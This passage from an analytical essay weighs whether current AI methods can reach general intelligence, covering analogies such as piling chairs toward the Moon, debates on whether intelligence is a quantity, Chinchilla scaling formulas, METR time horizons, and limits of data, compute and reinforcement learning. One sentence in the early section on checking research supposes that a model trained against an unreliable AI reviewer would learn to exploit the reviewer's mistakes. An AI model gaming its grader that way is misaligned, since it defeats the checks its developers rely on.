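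Some of the evidence fits this well. The company Prime Intellect ran a contest in which agents had to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that took 3,290. It told the agents that a better method existed but left them to find it. Kirgis and colleagues list this among several cases in which agents beat a human baseline at automatically scored AI research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newest models still didn't meet the standard for an employee.

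But a skeptic who says that models have new ideas only where a program can check them has conceded that models have new ideas. Lean checks proofs and can't suggest an unfamiliar code or a chain of theta lifts. Human ideas also need testing. Physicists propose many theories, and experiments rule out most of them.

The range of things that can be checked isn't fixed either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", but he finds that category alarmingly large and includes AI research in it. Drugs and bridge designs can be tested too, though testing them is slower and more expensive than checking a proof. For research papers, an AI reviewer could perhaps provide the score. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues recognized that both papers were bad, but nobody knows whether they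 would have recognized a good one. A model trained to score well with an unreliable reviewer would learn to exploit the reviewer's mistakes.

The objection is strongest when applied to choosing questions. Bernhard Riemann posed his problem in 1859, Erdős in 1946 and Khot in 2002, and in each case a person had already seen that the problem was worth solving. No program can check whether a new question or concept is fruitful, and mathematicians sometimes need decades to find out.

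### Deriving general relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that would require a model to produce a new theory as well as solve a problem. The model would be trained only on what people knew in 1911, to see whether it derives general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because much of the groundwork for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had realized that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed box, and had used this to predict that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law can explain. The missing idea was that matter curves space and time, and that planets and light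 follow the curves. In Ord's terms, this idea makes Newton's law a special case within a larger and in some ways simpler structure. A strict skeptic might still call this recombination, since the physics and the geometry both existed, but by that standard Einstein didn't have a new idea either.

A model could partly check its work, because a correct theory must give the 43 arcseconds for Mercury and agree with Newton where gravity is weak. But many artificial formulas could pass both tests, so the model would also have to select the theory that explains more with fewer assumptions.

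Running the test fairly would be difficult. Later knowledge can leak into the training data through a modern preface or a misdated scan. The question can also give away the hardest step, as it would if it asked for a theory of gravity based on curved space. And the surviving text from before 1911 is probably a small fraction of the trillions of tokens that current models train on, so the model might be weaker for reasons unrelated to originality.

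For these reasons a failure would prove little. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, which doesn't show that they lacked general intelligence. A success without leaks or hints would be far more informative, because the model would have had to identify which puzzles mattered and what kind of theory could resolve them.

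## The analogy of piling chairs toward the Moon

A skeptic can accept that AI systems prove famous conjectures and win unfamiliar games, and still think that the method behind them will never produce general intelligence. A popular analogy compares this method to stacking chairs to reach the Moon. Each chair brings the climber closer, but no stack of chairs will ever get there.

In a version of the story published by the online magazine Mind Matters (2023), a tribe gets slightly closer to the Moon by standing on a hut. The tribe then puts all its resources into building a gigantic hut and eventually runs out of mud and rocks.

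### From a climbed tree to winged aircraft

The reasoning is almost as old as AI research. In the 1950s, researchers in machine translation soon had computers looking up words in a stored dictionary. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel as saying that the researchers solved so many problems in the first year that they thought a working system was just around the corner. But those were the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of taking early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal.

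Dreyfus thought the whole field was making this mistake. An early AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, climbing a tree would count as progress on a trip to the Moon. He later made the same point with a hill, since climbing one is no reason to expect to reach the sky.

Dreyfus also asked whether the obstacle facing AI was more like the speed of light or the top of a tree. An object approaching the speed of light gets harder and harder to accelerate, so the increasing effort gives some warning of the limit. A tree climber may make steady progress until the tree ends. If AI research is like climbing a tree, steady improvement does not show that the limit is far away.

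The paper's title refers to the alchemists, who could distill quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Their goal was possible, but no chemical process could achieve it. Physicists have since made small amounts of gold from other elements in particle accelerators.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar point in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, where he compares AI's first decades to the era of balloons, kites and gliders. In his analogy, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) then supplied an engine good enough for powered flight. Brooks expected the resulting aircraft to transform the world, but he places human-level intelligence on the Moon. Wings need air, so getting there takes rockets, which work on different principles and which AI researchers would still have to invent.

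Brooks acknowledges that the analogy proves little. He says that he held the belief before he found the analogy, and that nobody knows how deep "our gravity well" is, meaning how hard it is to reach human-level intelligence. Two hundred years ago, he notes, nobody could have made a convincing case for or against chemical rockets reaching the Moon, because people did not yet know the relevant chemistry and physics.

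### The premise that does the work

The analogy amounts to this argument:

1. Progress on the chosen measure is real.
2. The method has a ceiling below the goal.
3. So progress on the measure is no evidence that the method will reach the goal.

Skeptics concede the first premise to the enthusiasts, so their argument depends entirely on the second, that there is a ceiling. People can easily overlook this because the analogy also supports the more modest point that a ceiling might exist, so early success doesn't guarantee eventual success. Accepting that point is enough to avoid the first-step fallacy.

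The analogy correctly shows that progress doesn't guarantee success, because a measure can improve while the goal requires something else. The taxi network trained on shortest routes almost always made legal turns without learning the map, and more of the same routes would probably have improved its score without teaching it where the other streets led. Enthusiasts who extrapolate a trend to general intelligence often ignore this possibility. But the analogy also makes it tempting to conclude that the method will never produce general intelligence, which is a much stronger claim.

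Progress can also be evidence without being a guarantee. Suppose someone divides the way to the goal into ten stages and thinks the method might stall after any of the first nine, or might never stall. If these ten possibilities are equally likely, the chance of reaching the goal is 10%. Once the method has completed six stages, it can no longer stall after any of the first five, and the chance rises to 20%. After nine stages it is 50%. The equal chances are arbitrary, but the chance of success rises whenever the method gets past a point where it might have stalled. The first ten chairs don't raise the chance of reaching the Moon, because everybody already knows that the pile will fail much higher up.

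### Why a pile of chairs fails

Distance alone does not explain why a pile of chairs can't reach the Moon. The Moon is about 384,400 km away. If each stacked chair adds half a meter, the pile needs about 770 million chairs, fewer than one for every ten people alive. A pile that started with one chair would be tall enough after 30 doublings. The computation used to train the largest neural networks has doubled far more than 30 times since the 1950s.

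The obstacle is weight. Suppose the builder gives up on chairs and uses something much sturdier, a solid column of aluminum alloy that can withstand a pressure of 250 million pascals. The pressure at the bottom of a column equals its density times the acceleration of gravity times its height. Aluminum has a density of about 2,700 kilograms per cubic meter, so the greatest possible height is

h = 250,000,000 / (2,700 × 9.8) ≈ 9,400 meters

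Once the column is a little taller than Mount Everest, it crushes its own base. Making it thicker doesn't help, because doubling its cross-section also doubles its weight. The Moon is about 40,000 times higher than that.

A column that widens toward the bottom can go somewhat higher, but its cross-section has to grow by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional 9.4 km. A tower 100 km high would have to be about 200 times as wide at the bottom as at the top. For a tower to the Moon, even allowing for weaker gravity higher up, the base would have to be wider than the observable universe.

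So the second premise is true of chairs. Anyone can calculate the maximum height of a pile from a few measured quantities, and it doesn't depend on the builder's skill. That height is so far short of the Moon that no refinement could make up the difference.

### Whether neural networks have a known ceiling

An equivalent argument about neural networks would identify something that general intelligence requires, calculate how much of it a network can achieve, and show that this is too little. Theorists have found some real limits, but adding a ReLU removes the one on networks without nonlinearities, and letting transformers write out intermediate steps removes the probable one on answering in a single pass. The intractability proof by van Rooij and colleagues would be the right kind of argument if it applied to human behavior, but it covers only the general problem of learning arbitrary patterns.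 Data or money could also run out, like the tribe's mud, but no simple formula predicts how capable networks would be by then.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert separated three of Dreyfus's claims: that computers have a limit somewhere, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was near. He replied to the first that knowing a limit exists has no bearing on research unless someone says where it is.

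Papert thought the other two claims rested on out-of-date and very small experiments. He said Dreyfus's theory allowed for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the machines of their first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert later arranged for him to play a new program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair defense, but it means his statement is not evidence of a nearby limit.

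Papert's list of four barriers helps to sort out the analogies. No finite machine can overcome a Turing barrier. A theory barrier exists because people don't know enough yet, an economic barrier because they lack the money, and a people barrier because too few talented researchers are available. People have reached the Moon, so the barrier to getting there wasn't a Turing barrier, although the chairs suggest an absolute limit of that kind. Before rockets, people mostly lacked knowledge, and Brooks says the same of AI today. His conclusion that human-level intelligence will stay out of reach for "a long, long time" doesn't follow, because nobody can tell in advance when a missing idea will turn up.

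Neural networks have faced a proven limit before, and Papert helped prove it. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a book about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. They showed that such a network can't work out whether the number of active inputs is odd or even unless it has an impractically large number of hand-designed feature detectors. Papert had asked Dreyfus to say exactly where the limit was, and this result did that for single-layer networks.

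But *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, points out that the theorem didn't apply to networks with more layers. The XOR network, for example, needs just two hidden units to solve the smallest case of the odd-or-even problem. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers. Almost everyone in AI nevertheless treated the limit on one design as a limit on the whole approach, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded researchers still worked on neural networks.

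### Cases where more of the same failed or worked

Machine translation followed the pattern of the chair analogy. A dictionary can list every meaning of "bank", but it doesn't show which one applies in a given sentence, and a bigger dictionary only adds more meanings to choose from. Computers translate well today because researchers replaced the dictionary method with neural networks.

Dreyfus expected chess to be another such case. Papert estimated that an average position has about 30 legal moves. A program that considers every possibility six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, must examine 30⁶ positions, or about 730 million, and each further move multiplies the work by 30. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this work by "zeroing in" on the interesting part of the board before they calculate, and that digital computers couldn't do so.

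The explosion was real, since a computer that examines every line of play can search only about four moves further if it is made a million times faster. But programmers found ways to skip lines that could not affect the choice of move, and searching a few moves further made programs much stronger. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions per second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. It also used special chips and extensive chess knowledge, but its main strength was the kind of search that Dreyfus had considered a dead end. To settle the question in 1965, someone would have needed to know how far ahead a program must search to beat a champion, as well as how fast the number of positions grows.

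The history of steam power includes both outcomes. *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026) begins with the pumps that removed water from coal mines from 1712 onward. A separate condenser made engines efficient enough to run factories 57 years later. Boats and locomotives followed. By about 1838 steamships could carry enough coal to cross an ocean with room for profitable cargo, and from 1884 steam turbines generated electricity, as they still do. But steam then lost the competition to power cars, and it was never the right technology for airplanes or rockets.

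Steam power still had far to go in 1760 and in 1830, but anyone who expected in 1900 that it would power everything would have been wrong. Geometry partly explains why steam suited ships better than airplanes. If a shipbuilder doubles every dimension of a steamship, it has about eight times as much room for coal but only about four times as much drag, so bigger ships can go farther. Isambard Kingdom Brunel relied on this when he designed the *Great Western*, which crossed the Atlantic in 1838. Doubling every dimension of an airplane also multiplies its weight by about eight, but its wing area only by four, so a heavy steam engine is no easier to lift in a bigger plane. People could only learn whether a larger size would help by doing the calculation for each case.

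Brooks concludes only that neural networks and reinforcement learning have succeeded repeatedly, that nobody knows how far they can go, and that researchers should work on successors now because new technologies take decades to become practical. He adds that newer technologies have eventually replaced all older ones. This is a good reason to expect that something will replace neural networks, but it doesn't rule out that they will reach general intelligence first, the way propeller planes crossed the Atlantic long before jets replaced them.

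The comparison also depends on what counts as "the same". Language models remained weak at even the first version of the ARC puzzles when developers only scaled up pretraining, but solved them once developers trained the models to reason at length. A skeptic can call that training a new invention and say that the chairs failed and a rocket succeeded. But if every network trained by gradient descent is another chair, the skeptic has to explain how piling up chairs led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Claude. Brooks's own standard is fairly generous to current methods, since he still classes modern planes as winged aircraft even though he notes that none of their engines work like those of 1903 or 1920. To keep the analogy testable, skeptics should say in advance which changes would count as a rocket.

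One reader of Brooks's essay found another weakness in the analogy. The space between an airplane and the Moon is empty, but AI researchers keep building useful things between today's systems and human-level intelligence. The reader thought this might encourage people to keep extending current methods, like building longer ladders, or might give them working parts for a different method, the rocket. Unlike a chair, an AI system could also help invent its successor, although the models that Owen and Bye tested were poor at inventing training methods.

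### Whether intelligence has a height

The analogies with chairs, trees and rockets all treat intelligence as a height or a distance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, draws it as a line. He argues that a "village idiot" and Einstein have brains of nearly the same design and that both are much farther from a chimpanzee than from each other, although in everyday life they seem to be at opposite ends of the line. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

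The essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes Altman's formula and objects that nobody has shown intelligence comes in amounts. He uses a test from the psychologist Joel Michell. Length is a quantity because lengths add up. A two-meter stick and a three-meter stick, laid end to end, are as long as a five-meter stick. IQ scores don't work like this. They place a person relative to the average of a group, and the scale has no zero, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 70. Brock compares them to the Mohs scale, which ranks the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 by which mineral scratches which. Topaz, corundum and diamond rank 8, 9 and 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

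This is a serious problem for some forecasts. Suppose three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 on a scale that only ranks them. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, which ranks the models in the same order. Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either. Nobody can therefore extrapolate such scores to predict when models will reach a given level. The objection does not apply to forecasts of measurable quantities, such as a model's loss or the cost of a task, unless someone converts them into amounts of intelligence.

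The objection weakens the chair analogy just as much. If intelligence has no distances, nobody can say that today's systems are standing on a chair while general intelligence is on the Moon, so a skeptic cannot consistently use both arguments.

The objection also doesn't show that machines can't be generally intelligent. Diamond scratches every other mineral on the Mohs scale, and people knew this before they could say how many times harder it is. Similarly, we can check whether a system meets the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues by making ten comparisons with an educated adult, without calculating a total amount of intelligence.

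The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection in *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency in a statistic called g. Pinker defends g as a measure of differences among people but considers it irrelevant to AI, because it describes only the narrow range that humans occupy and doesn't explain how thinking works.

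In 2026 Pinker repeated the point in a public exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, mostly about whether AI could destroy humanity. Pinker rejected the idea that intelligence is "a quantity of power" that increases from animals through people to superhuman machines. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn many facts about the world only by observing and experimenting. Both points seem right, but they also apply to people, so they can't show that AI must remain below human level.

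In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only this. He adds that researchers have found a general factor like g in rats and other animals, and that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

That pattern doesn't require a single underlying quantity. Newer cars tend to be faster, safer and more economical because engineers have improved many things at once. The pattern still matters in practice, because a model that improves at one task will probably improve at others. The connection can be loose, though. Inkling 2 Small, for example, did well on the ARC grid puzzles and very badly on the ARC games.

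Alexander expects progress to level off eventually but sees no compelling reason to place the limit at any particular point, such as just below human level. This is close to Papert's answer to Dreyfus, and is a good reply to anyone who claims there is a limit without saying where it is. But it doesn't show that the limit is above human level, because a limit that could be anywhere could also be just ahead. Alexander has better evidence in the record he describes of Pinker doubting, at one GPT generation after another, that the next would be much better. Each generation that did improve ruled out one more place where the limit might have been, as in the ten-stage example. Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

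## What scaling curves show and where they could stop

If neural networks have a limit below general intelligence, the first sign might be a bend in the curves that developers use to plan training runs. Some people expected a bend in 2020. In May of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, records its author's surprise that the loss kept falling as OpenAI had forecast from much smaller models. The author had thought the gains might taper off before 100 billion weights. The essay's hypothesis is that intelligence is little more than simple units and learning algorithms, given varied experience on an enormous scale.

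### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team then built:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

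E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable. For example, a sentence that begins "My favorite color is" has several reasonable endings. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few weights to capture every pattern, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having seen too little text. Using ten times as many weights divides A/N^a by only about 2.2, and using ten times as much text divides B/D^b by only about 1.9.

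Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many of both, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The computation for a training run grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training the second model takes a hundred times as much. The loss falls by about 0.12, or 6%. Developers often convert loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1, so the larger model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among six equally likely tokens instead of seven.

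A hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by only about 0.13, but no model can get below a loss of E. The part above E, which a better model could remove, falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted it badly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89, an even smaller gain.

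These specific results are now out of date. The constants describe one family of transformers trained on one collection of text, and they don't carry over to a mixture-of-experts model trained on other data. DeepSeek's flagship model trained on more than 20 times as many tokens as Chinchilla did. The general shape of the curve has lasted, with steady gains that take more and more compute.

### Why loss is not ability

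Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens reveal little about whether a model can do anything difficult. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation. A model that gives the right result a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on those tokens, and a model that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.1. Improving from 1% to 90% lowers the average loss by only 0.0045. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the change, although the model has gone from useless to fairly dependable at calculation.

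A model can also have high perplexity and still be capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

For ordinary models straight out of pretraining, loss predicts test performance fairly well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy on several popular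 tests directly from training compute. But such predictions require a test that already exists. Nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in a comment reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Reinforcement learning weakened the connection much more. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well their models predict. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic with that company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

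In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) lists values from both companies' charts. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
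| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can only be compared within one company. GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound, but not an upper bound, on what a model can do.

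These figures partly support the skeptics who said that pretraining had stalled. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that its test data was limited. But OpenAI's loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, so the plateau was temporary. Anthropic's loss has also dropped quickly in 2026.

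Public weights make it easier to estimate how much of the progress comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At equal perplexity, newer models' scores on the original version of the index rose by 6.9 points per year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points per year, so about half of the improvement came without better prediction, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to the leading closed models.

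### METR's time horizon

Index points are hard to relate to actual work. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures the difficulty of a task by how long people need for it. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

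1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time) and k controls how steeply the curve falls. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour one, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

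An agent with a four-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people four hours, though it usually works several times faster than they do. Its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

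The horizon has grown quickly, and its growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks for METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, compared with about threefold at the historical 210-day rate.

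Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar change in its index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

The individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an early result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks of two to four hours was based on only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the test had almost no tasks left that were hard enough for that model. Many of the human times for the longest tasks are also guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same errors changed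 the doubling time by less than 10%, because an error that affects all models alike moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

Even a reliable doubling time doesn't prove that ability grows at a constant rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the same objection as Brock, that no available scale measures ability in equal steps, and applies it to claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall".

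The most serious weakness is the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. For the November update, METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of them good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model was "clearly below" it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, Naam's horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Employees might give a model tasks that nobody could complete as described, and Naam converted the extrapolated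 horizons from index scores rather than measuring them. Still, such errors would have to be huge to explain a factor of 33, so a skeptic has good reason not to read "a work week" as a week of an ordinary employee's job.

### Running out of text

The number of training tokens, D in the Chinchilla scaling law, can't grow forever. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are already about a ninth of that stock.

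With the corrected constants, the formula predicts that going from 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by only about 0.013. That calculation extrapolates far beyond the range of the original experiments, so the exact number is unreliable. But if it is even roughly right, more human text of the same kind would bring little further progress, whether or not the supply runs out.

Developers can get around the shortage by reusing text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same data up to about four times is nearly as good as training on new data. Developers can also generate text, as the K2-Horizon team did for much of its training data.

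A model can learn from text that another model wrote when a program can check that text. The program can discard incorrect proofs or solutions, and the remaining text then contains information that the generating model didn't reliably have. AlphaZero learned chess from games it had generated itself. Generated text can't supply plain facts that the generating model lacks, such as the population of a town it has never heard of. The shortage of training data is therefore worst in fields where neither new human text nor an automatic check is available.

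### Computation, energy and money

By the Chinchilla formula, each halving of the removable loss takes about a hundred times as much computation. Three halvings would take about a million times as much, which a rough calculation shows is more than anyone can pay for.

An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in four days. A run a hundred times larger would take that station more than a year to power. One ten thousand times larger would use over a fifth of the electricity that the United States generates in a year, and one a million times larger would use far more than the whole world generates in a year. Newer chips do more with the same energy,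 but not thousands of times more.

Money also limits scaling. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) puts the capital spending of Alphabet and other large technology companies at roughly $760 billion. Seven more doublings would bring it to about $97 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year. Spending can't keep doubling for long, and any trend that depends on that doubling will have to slow.

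The main reply is that developers have needed much less computation than these figures suggest, because their algorithms keep improving. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan writes that recent gains in ability have come mostly from better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a similar, earlier case at OpenAI, which gained more by extending the later stages of training than it would have from a larger pretraining run.

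This reply is weaker if finding better algorithms takes more and more computation, because a shortage of chips or electricity would then slow that work too. Kaplan also says that computation may be the most important resource for AI research, since companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A modest final training run can follow thousands of expensive trials.

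Developers can also use more computation when a model answers instead of when it trains. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of every 100 attempts on average. With 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once, and a proof checker such as Lean can pick out the correct solution. Without a checker, somebody has to find the few right answers among nearly 300 wrong ones. A longer chain of thought helps in more situations, because the model can notice some of its own mistakes. But users pay for this computation with every task, whereas a company pays for training once.

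### The thin signal in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has supplied much of the recent progress, but the information it can get from each attempt is limited. When a verifier reports only success or failure, the result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. If the model succeeds once in 100 tries, each result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every result is a predictable failure. A token of ordinary text carries about 2.8 bits at Chinchilla's loss. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens before it gets a score therefore learns from one bit or less, while the same amount of text in pretraining would supply up to 280,000 bits. Toby Ord made a version of this argument in 2025. The argument is stronger for longer tasks, because a week-long task produces very few results per unit of computation.

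The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Most of the information in a text concerns the writer's choice of words, which matters little for solving problems, while the single bit from a verifier concerns exactly what the developer wants. Developers can also give the model more information by scoring intermediate steps, which made parity and long multiplication much easier to learn. They can choose problems that the model solves about half the time, because those results are the most informative. Once a specialist model has learned a skill this way, another model can learn to match its outputs token by token instead of relying on a single score, as in DeepSeek's training.

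The forum post *METR Time Horizons* makes a related argument that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed partly to the low initial spending on reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the budget reasoning is sound, and the coming year will test the rest of the argument.

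### Whether every exponential becomes an S-curve

Skeptics often answer charts like METR's by saying that no exponential lasts. Bacteria in a dish double until they run out of food, and then their number levels off, forming an S-curve, whose simplest form is the logistic curve. AI progress must also level off eventually because the Earth has limited energy and matter, and even Scott Alexander accepts this.

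We can't tell from the principle or from the early part of the curve where the curve will bend. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first roughly doubles every year. The table compares endless doubling with two logistic curves, with ceilings of 100 and 10,000.

| Year | Endless doubling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 929 |
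| 15 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 7,662 |

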